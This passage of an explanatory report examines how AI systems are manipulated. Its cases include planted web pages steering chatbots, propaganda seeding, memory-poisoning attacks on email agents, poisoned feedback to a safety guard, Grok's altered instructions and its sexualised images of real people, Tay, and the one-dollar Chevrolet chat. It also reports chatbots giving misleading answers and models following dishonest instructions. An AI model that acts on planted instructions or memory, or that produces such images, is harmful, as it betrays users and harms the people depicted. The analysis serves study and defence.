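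| Retrieved pages | Anyone who can publish online | Everyone whose question brings up the page | Until the page disappears, better pages outrank it or the company blocks it |
| Agent memory | Anyone whose messages or pages the agent reads | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | Until someone deletes the note |
| Standing instructions | The operator and its staff | Everyone who uses that product | Until the operator reverses the change |

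### An invented hot-dog champion

In 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested how easily a chatbot can be steered through the web pages it retrieves. As he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that had never taken place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google's search results were repeating the ranking as fact.

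For a planted page to work, the system has to fetch it and the model then has to believe it:

$$P(\text{false answer}) \approx P(\text{page fetched}) \times P(\text{model repeats the claim} \mid \text{page fetched})$$

Germain's subject made the first factor easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so a single page can dominate the results. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article had repeated the claim while explaining that it was false, and a few blog posts had repeated it too.

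The marketing agency Fractl tested the second factor separately by giving models simulated search results that always included the planted material. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), six of the nine models recommended an invented company in 94–100% of runs. This is probably close to a worst case, since on the real web the company would have to compete for a place in the results. Fractl also found that about half the recommended brands changed when it asked the same question twice, so a business that appears in one answer may not appear in the next.

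Companies have an obvious reason to try. Germain found chatbots repeating claims about a medical product from a fake study that the product's maker had put online. He also found them giving financial advice taken from sponsored articles. He mentions an unnamed study in which ChatGPT cited a company's own "best of" list, which ranked that company first, in about 44% of cases. People have tricked search engines in similar ways for decades, but a search engine shows who wrote a page, while a chatbot restates the claim in its own words and many users never open the link.

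### The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect

The Pravda network may be an attempt to do the same thing for a government. It consists of about 150 websites run from Moscow and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and that about 40 of them are in Russian and have addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

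NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported a month later that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. It had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread but didn't publish results for each chatbot, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*.

People have interpreted this result in two ways. NewsGuard's statement, quoted by Meduza (2025), refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning pages they fetch when someone asks a question, while Techdirt and the Alliance for Securing Democracy write about training data. If the claims come from retrieval, a company can largely end the problem by blocking 150 websites, but blocking does nothing for already trained models that have the claims in their parameters. Asking the same questions with web search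 switched off would help to separate the two explanations, which NewsGuard's overall figure can't do. The training route also looks harder for this network, because developers such as the Olmo 3 team remove duplicates, and a network of reposted articles would probably lose much of its volume at that step.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed that grooming was happening on any scale. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), so at least some of the answers that referred to such a site didn't repeat its claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources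 have covered so little that a search returns whatever else has been published.

The two figures are less contradictory than they look. NewsGuard chose stories the network had already spread, so it tested chatbots on the subjects where the network is strongest. Alyukov and colleagues call their analysis small-scale, and 13 prompts can't cover much of what people ask. The UTS article describes retrying two of NewsGuard's prompts, about a burnt effigy of Trump and a supposed Ukrainian ban on Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot both called the stories false. The article presents this as anecdotal, and the companies could have corrected those answers after NewsGuard published them.

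Deliberate seeding and data voids are compatible explanations, and Lawfare argues that both are at work. Germain's hot-dog article combined them on a small scale, since Germain deliberately planted it on a subject with no reliable coverage. A propaganda network could do the same more easily for a minor Ukrainian town or an obscure official than for the war as a whole. The evidence suggests that chatbots occasionally repeat the network's claims, mostly where little else is available. It doesn't show that 3.6 million articles have shifted chatbots' answers about Russia in general.

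### Fake shops in shopping advice

A test published in November 2026 found chatbots pointing shoppers to risky websites, though it is harder to tell here whether anyone had tried to manipulate the chatbots. Podqi, a company that sells brand protection, ran the test and gave the results exclusively to The Verge. Podqi worked with Gauge, a firm that analyses AI search, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas en hasta 15%* (2026) notes that Madhappy, one of the tested brands, is a Podqi client. Podqi and its clients benefit if people worry about fake shops.

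Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five kinds of question about 151 brands in September, such as where to buy the brand and whether it had regional websites. It collected 2,265 answers from each chatbot. A risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Perplexity once presented a fake shop as the official website of Stüssy, a streetwear brand, and called it the best place to start for guaranteed authentic items.

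Landymore's *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026) reports that, of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned about it. ChatGPT included a warning in 24% of such answers and Perplexity in 2%. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* adds that these warnings weren't always useful. In an answer about Birkenstock, ChatGPT warned that copies were common and then cited a dead domain as a source.

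Podqi marked 718 of the 4,437 domains it checked as risky, but only 351 of these were suspected fakes, and the other 367 were inactive. The test therefore doesn't show that Perplexity sent shoppers to a fraudulent shop 15% of the time. Shoppers can't lose money to an inactive domain today, but it is still a weakness because anyone can register it and inherit the chatbot's recommendation. Carlini and colleagues similarly showed that a buyer of expired domains could replace the images in a training set.

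Podqi also wrote the questions and chose the brands in advance, including streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy. Clubic notes that Podqi didn't use the same AI model to classify the sites in both rounds of testing. The three chatbots' rates of 15%, 8% and 4% would average 9% if each gave the same number of answers, but CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports more than 18% of answers across the three and doesn't explain the difference.

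Another company's test partly supports the ranking, since it also put Perplexity last. In July 2026 Searchable published results from more than 72,000 questions about British shops. According to Infobae, Perplexity gave a dead link, a copy or the wrong business in 10% of cases, Gemini in 5% and ChatGPT in 4%. In response to the Podqi test, Perplexity said that research consistently finds it the most accurate AI, but it did not explain the Stüssy answer.

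The results also fit the data-void explanation. Risky sites appeared in 16% of answers to questions about regional websites, compared with 6% when the question was where to buy a brand. About 40 of the brands in the regional questions had no local shops, so no honest page could answer those questions. Risky sites appeared about half as often for large brands as for smaller ones. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* describes a similar gap, which opened when the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley disappeared as an independent retailer. Scammers put up convincing copies of its website, and in June 2026 the British firm Ask Silver found two of them among the sources of a ChatGPT answer, according to Infobae. Researchers suspected that the scammers were deliberately targeting AI models, but copies made to fool people and ordinary search engines would have the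 same effect. OpenAI said it had removed the copies from its search index, which needed no retraining.

### How a planted note gets into an agent's memory

A retrieved page has to win its place again each time someone asks a question. A note in an agent's memory has already got inside. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, a study from July, describe the cycle for an assistant that manages someone's email and calendar:

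1. **Write.** A message arrives and the agent processes it. Depending on the design, it then writes down a summary, a few facts, a useful sequence of actions or the message itself.
2. **Store.** The agent tags the note by content, links it to related notes and keeps it after the session ends.
3. **Recall.** When the user later asks for something, the agent looks for notes that match the request and adds them to the model's input.

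The agent is vulnerable because it writes notes about messages from strangers in the same way as notes about its user's wishes. Suppose an attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent stores this as a fact. Weeks later, the user asks the agent to send the colleague a document, and it uses the stored address and sends the document to the attacker. The user has typed nothing unusual, and the original email may no longer be in the inbox.

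Torres and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on five existing agent designs with four language models. The agents stored about 98% of the planted notes, and the notes took effect later in about 60% of cases. The attacker in these tests could send messages but couldn't open the memory, talk to the agent directly or influence what the user asked. Much of the earlier research gave the attacker one of these abilities. An attack called Zombie Agents required none of them, but it needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which a memory that removes duplicates would prevent.

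The gap between 98% and 60% arose mostly because some notes didn't match a later request or the model didn't act on them. The agents accepted nearly everything, so their users had little other protection. Torres and colleagues blame this on memory systems that keep whatever might be useful without checking whether it is safe. Both percentages are averages, and an attacker who knows the victim's colleagues and projects can write a more convincing message than a stranger can.

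Businesses have already tried to use assistants' memory for advertising. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported finding more than 50 different prompts that 31 companies had hidden behind buttons offering to summarise a web page with AI. The companies used the prompts to tell AI assistants to remember them as trusted sources. The count doesn't show how many assistants stored the note or gave worse advice afterwards. The people behind the prompts were marketers, which suggests that the method takes little skill.

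### What poisoned feedback did to a safety system

Memory can also hold a system's safety rules. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that reads each request before the main model does and decides whether to let it through. The guard keeps notes on past attacks. Each note pairs the conditions for blocking a type of request with those for allowing a harmless request that looks similar. Because the guard adds to its notes as it meets new attacks, anyone who can influence its feedback can try to make it learn the wrong rules.

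The researchers added notes that labelled harmful requests as safe in one attack and harmless requests as harmful in the other. The table shows the results at a 20% poisoning rate, the higher of the two rates they tested.

| | Harmful requests let through, after the attack that called them safe | Harmless requests refused, after the attack that called them harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.1% | 10.8% |
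| Poison through feedback | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| Poison written straight into the memory | 2.1% | 32.1% |
| The same, with less trust in unchecked notes | 2.1% | 10.8% |

The attacks hardly made the guard more permissive. The rise from 2.1% to 2.5% would be a single extra request if the test had 240 requests, a size that fits all the published percentages. One reason for the small effect is that poisoned notes rarely came up. Those that had entered through feedback appeared between 2.3% and 7.5% of the time, and a separate check by a language model then discarded 33–40% of the ones that appeared. The guard also treats its notes as advice and decides each request itself.

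When the attacker could write directly to the memory, refusals of harmless requests nearly tripled from the clean rate, although poisoned notes came up only a little more often than before (9.2% of the time instead of 7.5%). A note written to exploit the guard evidently did more damage each time it came up than one that had passed through the normal learning process. Choi and colleagues compare this to a denial of service on particular topics. That might be enough for a competitor or vandal, though it wouldn't help a criminal who wants harmful answers.

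The last row of the table comes from a simple change to how the guard ranks its notes. It turns each request and each note into a list of numbers and measures the cosine c between them, which runs from −1 for opposite to 1 for a perfect match. The ranking score is

$$\text{score} = w \times \frac{1 + c}{2}$$

where w is the weight the system gives to the note's origin. A planted note that matches a request with c = 0.8 scores 0.9 at full weight. If unchecked notes get a weight of 0.1, the same note scores 0.09, while a checked note with no particular relevance, c = 0, scores 0.5. Even a perfect match can't score more than 0.1. The planted notes therefore stopped coming up at all. The price is that useful new lessons also have almost no influence until someone has checked them, which removes part of the point of a guard that learns as it works.

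These results look far more reassuring than the 60% that Torres and colleagues measured, but the two systems use memory for different things. An email agent has little reason to check an address it recalls, whereas the guard weighs its notes against the current request. Torres and colleagues were also testing their attack on other people's designs, while Choi and colleagues were testing their own product's resistance. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the guard's full instructions and tailors the "allow" half of a note to them, which they acknowledge could work better.

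### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

Outsiders normally can't change the standing instructions, so a harmful change to them comes from inside the company. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provides two public examples, both from the version that replies to posts on the social network X.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that the change broke its internal policies and that the person, whom it didn't name, had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor the bot around the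 clock.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology four days later, xAI blamed an update to the code that prepares the bot's input, which it said was independent of the language model. For 16 hours, the update had made Grok susceptible to the posts it was reading, including extremist ones. xAI singled out instructions to be blunt without worrying about offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to be engaging. It said these had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce the user's existing views.

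By xAI's account, then, an insider deliberately caused the May episode, while the company caused the July one by its own mistake. The July instructions named no political view for Grok to promote. They made it copy the tone of what it read, and the users supplied the rest. Unlike GPT-4o's sycophancy, neither episode involved any retraining, by xAI's account. (The later abuse of Grok's image tool was a different problem, since it relied on users' requests.)

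The explanations come only from xAI, and outsiders could not confirm that the model's parameters were the same before, during and after. Publishing the instructions helps, but xAI was already doing so by July. A published file also can't show what other code adds to the input before it reaches the model.

### Can steered answers become training data?

A steered answer might continue to influence models after the text that steered it is gone, if someone later trains a model on that answer. People post chatbot answers on websites that crawlers copy, and developers train directly on conversations such as those in WildChat. If a chatbot had repeated a false claim from a web page in one of those conversations, deleting the page wouldn't remove the claim from the conversation, and the next model trained on it could learn the claim without retrieving the page.

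Experiments support several of the steps separately. Graf and colleagues' measurements of planted comments suggest that about 4% of comments on pages that allow them would get through text extraction and Olmo 3's filters (0.719 × 0.055). If 10,000 people posted a chatbot's false answer as a comment on such pages, roughly 400 copies would get through. Removing duplicates would reduce that number, though perhaps not by much, since a chatbot rarely words a claim the same way twice. True documents would far outnumber 400 copies on a famous subject, but in a data void the copies could make up most of the next model's training text on the subject.

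The full loop, in which planted articles steer a chatbot whose answers then train another model, has so far been argued for but not demonstrated. Techdirt and the Alliance for Securing Democracy assert that the Pravda network's articles end up inside trained models, but NewsGuard tested finished chatbots and couldn't trace an answer to its source. Techdirt and the Alliance are also describing a shorter route, in which models train on the planted articles themselves. To demonstrate the full loop, researchers would have to collect steered answers from a real service, train one model with them and another without, and ask both about the planted claim with retrieval switched off.

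## How opportunistic users exploit a known weakness

After Thomas Germain explained how he had made himself a hot-dog-eating champion, Katie Notopoulos used the same trick to try to take the title. She is a harmless example of an opportunistic user. In most cases, someone finds a weakness, often out of curiosity, and tells others about it. Some of them exploit it, and eventually the operator notices and reacts.

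### Why publication matters so much

A simple rule describes when it pays to exploit a weakness:

$$p\,G > E + q\,F$$

Here p is the chance that an attempt works, G is what success is worth to the user, E is the effort, q is the chance of punishment and F is how severe the punishment would be. G can be money, a good joke or a moment of attention. Publishing a method raises p, because the method is known to work, and cuts E from hours of experimenting to a minute of copying, even though the model stays the same.

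In an invented example, a chatbot has a million users, and successfully exploiting a weakness is worth $10 to them on average. Some value it far more than others, and the share who value it above g dollars is e^(−g/10). A user tries if success is worth more than (E + qF)/p. Before publication, all million users could look for the weakness. Afterwards, only the 20,000 who hear about it might try.

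| Situation | p | E | qF | Value needed to act | Exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0.2 | $25 | $1 | $130 | 2 |
| After publication | 0.8 | $1 | $1 | $2.50 | 15,600 |
| After publication, punishment five times as likely | 0.8 | $1 | $5 | $7.50 | 9,400 |
| After publication, with an $8 fee to use the tool | 0.8 | $9 | $1 | $12.50 | 5,700 |
| After publication, with a partial repair | 0.05 | $1 | $1 | $40 | 370 |

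The number of exploiters rises nearly 7,000-fold, although only one user in 50 hears the news. The exact figure means little because it depends on how many people place a very high value on success. The rule also treats searching as a deterrent, though many people who find weaknesses enjoy the search. But the number of exploiters rises for any reasonable inputs. The repair works best in this example because a low chance of success makes every other deterrent matter more. At p = 0.05, a user needs an average of 20 attempts to succeed once.

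The rule does not include harm to other people. Such harm affects the user's decision only if it carries a legal penalty or troubles the user's conscience.

### Tay and what it learned

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or sexist, and Microsoft took it offline. Two days after the launch, Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which it did not specify. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but it accepted responsibility for overlooking this one.

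Many of the chatbot Tay's worst posts were words that users had asked it to repeat. People often say that users taught Tay to be racist in a day, but repeating a sentence requires no learning and can leave the chatbot unchanged.

Tay also wrote offensive posts that weren't copied from users. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive conversation of its own. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Tay's website had promised "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", so learning from users is a plausible explanation. But that slogan could mean that Microsoft updated the model's parameters as conversations came in, stored notes about each user, or just fed the earlier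 part of a conversation back into the model. An offensive answer could also have come from text that Tay had learned from before its release.

Comparing Tay's answers to strangers over time would help show whether users had changed the system itself or only controlled what it posted. If an account that had never spoken to Tay asked a neutral question and got a worse answer in the fifteenth hour than in the first, other users' messages had probably changed the system. Microsoft published no such comparison. It's also unclear whether the company deliberately built the function that repeated users' messages or Tay learned to do this. The episode shows that users could control what Tay posted, but not that they poisoned its training.

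Microsoft had reason to expect Tay to behave better. Xiaoice, a chatbot it had run in China since late 2014, had held more than 40 million conversations apparently without a major incident, and Tay reportedly used similar technology. The two systems may have differed in some important way. Xiaoice may also have had the same weakness, but with fewer people in China who wanted to exploit it, or with users who were less able to show each other what they had done. Tay's replies were public tweets, so other users could see which methods worked.

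### The one-dollar Chevrolet

In 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. Upworthy recounts that he noticed a chat window labeled as running on ChatGPT. He asked it to write code to see how general it was, and it did. He posted screenshots on X, and other people rushed to the dealership's site to try the chatbot.

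One user, Chris Bakke, got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to accept one dollar for a 2024 Tahoe worth more than $76,000 and to call the deal legally binding. The dealership didn't sell him the car. It shut the chatbot down after his post about the exchange spread, and later brought back a version that apparently can't negotiate with customers. General Motors, which owns Chevrolet, issued a vague statement about the promise of AI and the importance of human judgement.

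White and Bakke had found different faults. White found that the dealership was offering the public a general-purpose assistant when it only needed one that could talk about cars, so every unrelated use wasted a little of the dealership's money. Bakke found a more serious fault, which was that the chatbot would make commitments nobody at the dealership had approved. White's screenshots showed nothing about prices, but thousands of people learned from them that the chatbot was badly supervised, and that was enough for Bakke to find the second fault.

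Bakke probably never expected to get the car. The reward was the joke and the audience, so the dealership could not remove the incentive by refusing to honour the deal. It had to change what the chatbot could do. A company that considers only financial losses will underestimate how many people want to try similar tricks.

### Grok's image tool

The misuse of Grok from late 2025 was far worse, and users didn't have to trick the model. Grok's account on X let people reply to a photograph and ask for an altered version, which it posted publicly. In late December many users began asking it to undress real women and children. People could already make such images with downloadable models, but they had to find and run one first. With Grok they only had to type a reply, and anyone who saw the resulting image could also see how to request one.

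On 31 December Elon Musk, who owns the company behind X and Grok, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images that Grok posted before and after. Grok posted 311,762 images in the preceding nine days and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many. The timing suggests that Musk's post had a large effect, though requests were already increasing and news coverage must have attracted more people. The count also includes harmless images and does not show how many people made the requests.

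There are several estimates of how many of the images were sexualised:

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | About 65%, or 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% |

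The Times ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images. It also counted men and children, and its definition included people in swimwear or underwear, so a higher figure is to be expected. A study by AI Forensics, described in Computer Weekly, found that 81% of the lightly dressed people presented as women. Most of the period it covered came before Musk's post, so such images were already common on a smaller scale, and X could have noticed them before the surge.

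The Center estimated that 23,000 of the images were sexualised images of children, which Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* works out as one every 41 seconds. The Center found 101 such images in the sample of 20,000, or about 0.5%, and extrapolated to a total of roughly 4.6 million images. Sampling error alone means the number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, but even the lower figure is very large for a mainstream product to publish in 11 days. Not every sexualised image of a child would meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, which varies between countries.

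For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At the Times's lower estimate, Grok posted that many sexualised images of women about every five hours, though the two aren't equivalent because a video takes more work than a picture.

X first limited the tool on 8 January by restricting image generation on the Grok account to paying users. This works like the fee in the invented example. The number of images fell considerably, but people willing to pay could carry on. The following week, X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither change applied to Grok's separate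 app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

That gap lasted. In October, CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had stopped British users of the separate service from viewing, making or sharing pornographic content. It also said Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images of people even when users told it the people had not consented. A rule against pornography doesn't necessarily cover such images, since a picture can humiliate someone without being pornographic.

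### The official inquiries

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun looking into the images by late January. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator for online safety, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's new restrictions but said its investigation would continue. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own inquiry.

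Ofcom is investigating X's precautions, not the behaviour of individual users. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists duties to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it, and similar duties concerning children. In mid-October, nine months after the images appeared, Ofcom had not reached a provisional finding. It said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied. If it thinks X has not, it must give X its provisional reasons and let it respond before making a final decision.

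The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that existing law should have prevented the scandal. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. In one, X acknowledged that people who spread child sexual abuse material work hard to evade controls, yet rated the risk as low. Vergnolle also cites reporting that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025.

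The EU has since banned AI tools for undressing people, and the ban took effect the week Vergnolle's article appeared. She doubts that a new rule will help if regulators don't enforce the one they have. She is right that X's reports left out an obvious risk, though the Commission still has to decide whether the law required X to include Grok. But the two rules cover different companies. The duty to assess risks applies only to the largest platforms, so enforcing it would not affect a small website that offers the same service. Her statement that Grok produced at least 23,000 illegal images of children goes beyond the evidence, because it treats an extrapolation as a minimum and assumes that all of them were illegal.

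### Why people may feel freer to exploit a machine

The decision rule leaves out conscience. Someone who would feel guilty about succeeding has an extra cost, M:

$$p\,G > E + q\,F + M$$

In the invented example, guilt equivalent to a $4 loss would reduce the number of exploiters after publication from 15,600 to 9,400, the same reduction as making punishment five times as likely. Experiments suggest that people can feel less guilt about exploiting a machine than about exploiting a person.

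Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, had people play simple games for money, some against another person and some against what they believed was an AI. In one game, the prisoner's dilemma, both players do fairly well if they cooperate, but each does better by not cooperating when the other does. The researchers also asked players what they expected the other to do, which separates two reasons for not cooperating. Players who expect to be cheated are protecting themselves, while those who expect cooperation are exploiting it.

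People expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, so distrust can't explain why they cooperated less with it. They also felt less guilty about taking advantage of it.

The players had a fair defence in the laboratory, because a program has no use for money and nobody gets hurt. Outside the laboratory, a machine usually stands in for someone. The Watsonville chatbot represented a dealership, and the photographs that people gave to Grok showed real women. If people react to the machine and not to whoever is behind it, they will tend to underrate the harm.

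The effect also varies between cultures. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, a 2025 follow-up by Karpus and other colleagues, Americans again exploited cooperative machines more than cooperative people, while Japanese participants treated the two about equally. The researchers suggest that people in Japan feel as guilty about exploiting a machine as about exploiting a person. Two countries are too few to establish what causes the difference, but the result is evidence against the idea that people everywhere are naturally inclined to exploit machines.

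Using a machine to cheat somebody else is a different matter from cheating the machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people saw the result of a die roll and reported it. They earned more for a higher number, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the number themselves, and others had a machine report it for them, after instructing it in one of three ways:

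- **Rules:** they specified what the machine should report for each roll.
- **Training data:** they chose which set of example reports the machine would learn from. Some sets were honest and others were not.
- **Goals:** they chose how far the machine should favour accuracy or profit.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, but more than 80% of those who set a goal for a machine chose at least some dishonesty. Choosing training data also led to more cheating than writing rules did. Köbis and colleagues think people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to say exactly what they want. Someone who writes a rule that turns a one into a six has plainly decided to lie, whereas someone who picks a set of examples or moves a slider towards profit can tell themselves the machine made the choice.

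The training-data condition is the closest this research comes to data poisoning by ordinary people. The participants, who had no technical skill, only had to choose a dataset that would teach the model behavior that suited them. They didn't need to write any bad examples. A manager would be doing something very similar by having a company's model trained on its most profitable sales conversations without asking how many of them misled the customer.

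Later experiments had people write instructions to language models, and compared the models with human agents. The models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human agents did. The difference in how often people asked for cheating was smaller, and they did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. Explicitly forbidding the particular form of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The stakes were a few dollars at most, and some people who would misreport a die roll would not commit fraud. Still, the experiments suggest that the need to find a willing accomplice is less of an obstacle to dishonesty when a machine can do the job.

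### Motives, and who bears the harm

People exploit weaknesses for different reasons, and the reason affects who gets hurt.

| Motive | Example | Harm to the operator | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The 31 companies that tried to plant self-promotion in AI assistants' memory | Users trust the assistant less | Users get biased advice, and honest competitors lose business |
| Amusement | The one-dollar Chevrolet | Embarrassment and the loss of a sales tool | Very little |
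| Ideology | Racist posts from Tay | A public apology and a cancelled product | The groups that the posts insulted |
| Abuse | Undressing people with Grok | Investigations and restrictions | The people in the pictures |
| Testing | White's first question to the dealership's chatbot | Embarrassment, but also a warning | None, unless others copy it before the operator reacts |

These motives mix easily. Some of the people who got Tay to post racist abuse were probably committed racists, others wanted to see what a large company's chatbot could be made to say, and the posts look the same either way. One person's test can also lead others to exploit the weakness, as happened in Watsonville. White harmed nobody by asking for some code, but the publicity brought the crowd.

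Operators seem to react fastest when they bear most of the harm themselves. Microsoft withdrew Tay within 16 hours, and the dealership switched off its chatbot soon after Bakke's post spread. X took eight days after Musk's post to impose its first limit, which left paying customers free to continue. Its head of product announced on 6 January that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, although he didn't mention the images. Three cases can't establish a rule, and restricting a popular feature of a social network is harder than removing a dealership's chat window. But an operator that gains users from abuse that harms strangers has little commercial reason to hurry, which is the usual argument for outside penalties.

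Penalties aimed only at users would be much less effective at this scale. If a regulator had to identify the person behind each of 1.8 million images, nearly all of those people would escape punishment, and the expected penalty qF would stay close to zero. The operator is a single company that can reduce p for every user by changing one product.

### Who answers for what a chatbot says

An operator clearly does not have to sell a car for a dollar, but it is less clear what the operator owes a customer its chatbot has misled.

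Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

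The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, a principle that requires a company to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and to compensate a customer who loses money by reasonably relying on a false statement. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

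Unlike Bakke, Moffatt reasonably relied on a chatbot's answer. Moffatt asked an honest question, got a believable answer and spent money because of it. Bakke had steered the dealership's chatbot into its answer, knew the price was absurd and lost nothing when the dealership refused. No court ruled on his offer, but common-law courts generally don't let a buyer enforce a deal the buyer knows is a mistake.

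A case from Toronto in June 2026 falls between these two, but is much closer to Moffatt's. Zack Giacomelli, a funeral director, wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to the dealership. He agreed a price in an online chat with Quinn, which he said he hadn't known was a chatbot. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, describes the offer as quite reasonable and enough to pay off his car loan. The dealership then telephoned to withdraw it. Carscoops puts the pricing mistake at $7,000. The dealership honoured the offer after the broadcaster CBC began asking about it.

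Giacomelli had tricked nobody, and a dealer might plausibly pay the price he was offered. In court, the dealership could have argued that he lost nothing, because he still had the car when it withdrew the offer. That would be a stronger defence against a misrepresentation claim than Air Canada's. He could have replied that the two sides had made a contract, in which case it wouldn't matter whether a person or a program had typed the offer. The dealership gave in, so no court tested either argument. Decisions of the tribunal in Moffatt's case don't bind other courts, so the law here is less settled than headlines suggest.

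Both customers got their money, but one had to bring a legal claim over a few hundred dollars and the other needed a national broadcaster to get involved. Most people would do neither, so a company can often leave its customers to bear the cost of its chatbot's mistakes, even if a court would hold it liable.

A rule that made companies honour everything their chatbots say would fix that, but it would also give opportunists a reason to hunt for mistakes. Under such a rule, the Watsonville attempt would have been worth $76,000. A test of reasonable reliance avoids this because it protects only customers who believed the answer. The test is hard to apply when someone has read online that a shop's chatbot grants refunds too easily, and then asks for one in ordinary words. The transcript would look like an honest customer's, and the shop would have to prove what the customer knew.

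## Detecting manipulation and limiting the damage

A developer can keep bad data out of a model, find it after training, or withdraw a faulty version before customers lose money and need compensation. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against poisoning by whether they work before, during or after training. Those that work after training generally need the model's parameters and a small set of clean data, so a company that only sends questions to someone else's model can't use most of them.

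| Defence | What it needs | What it catches | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
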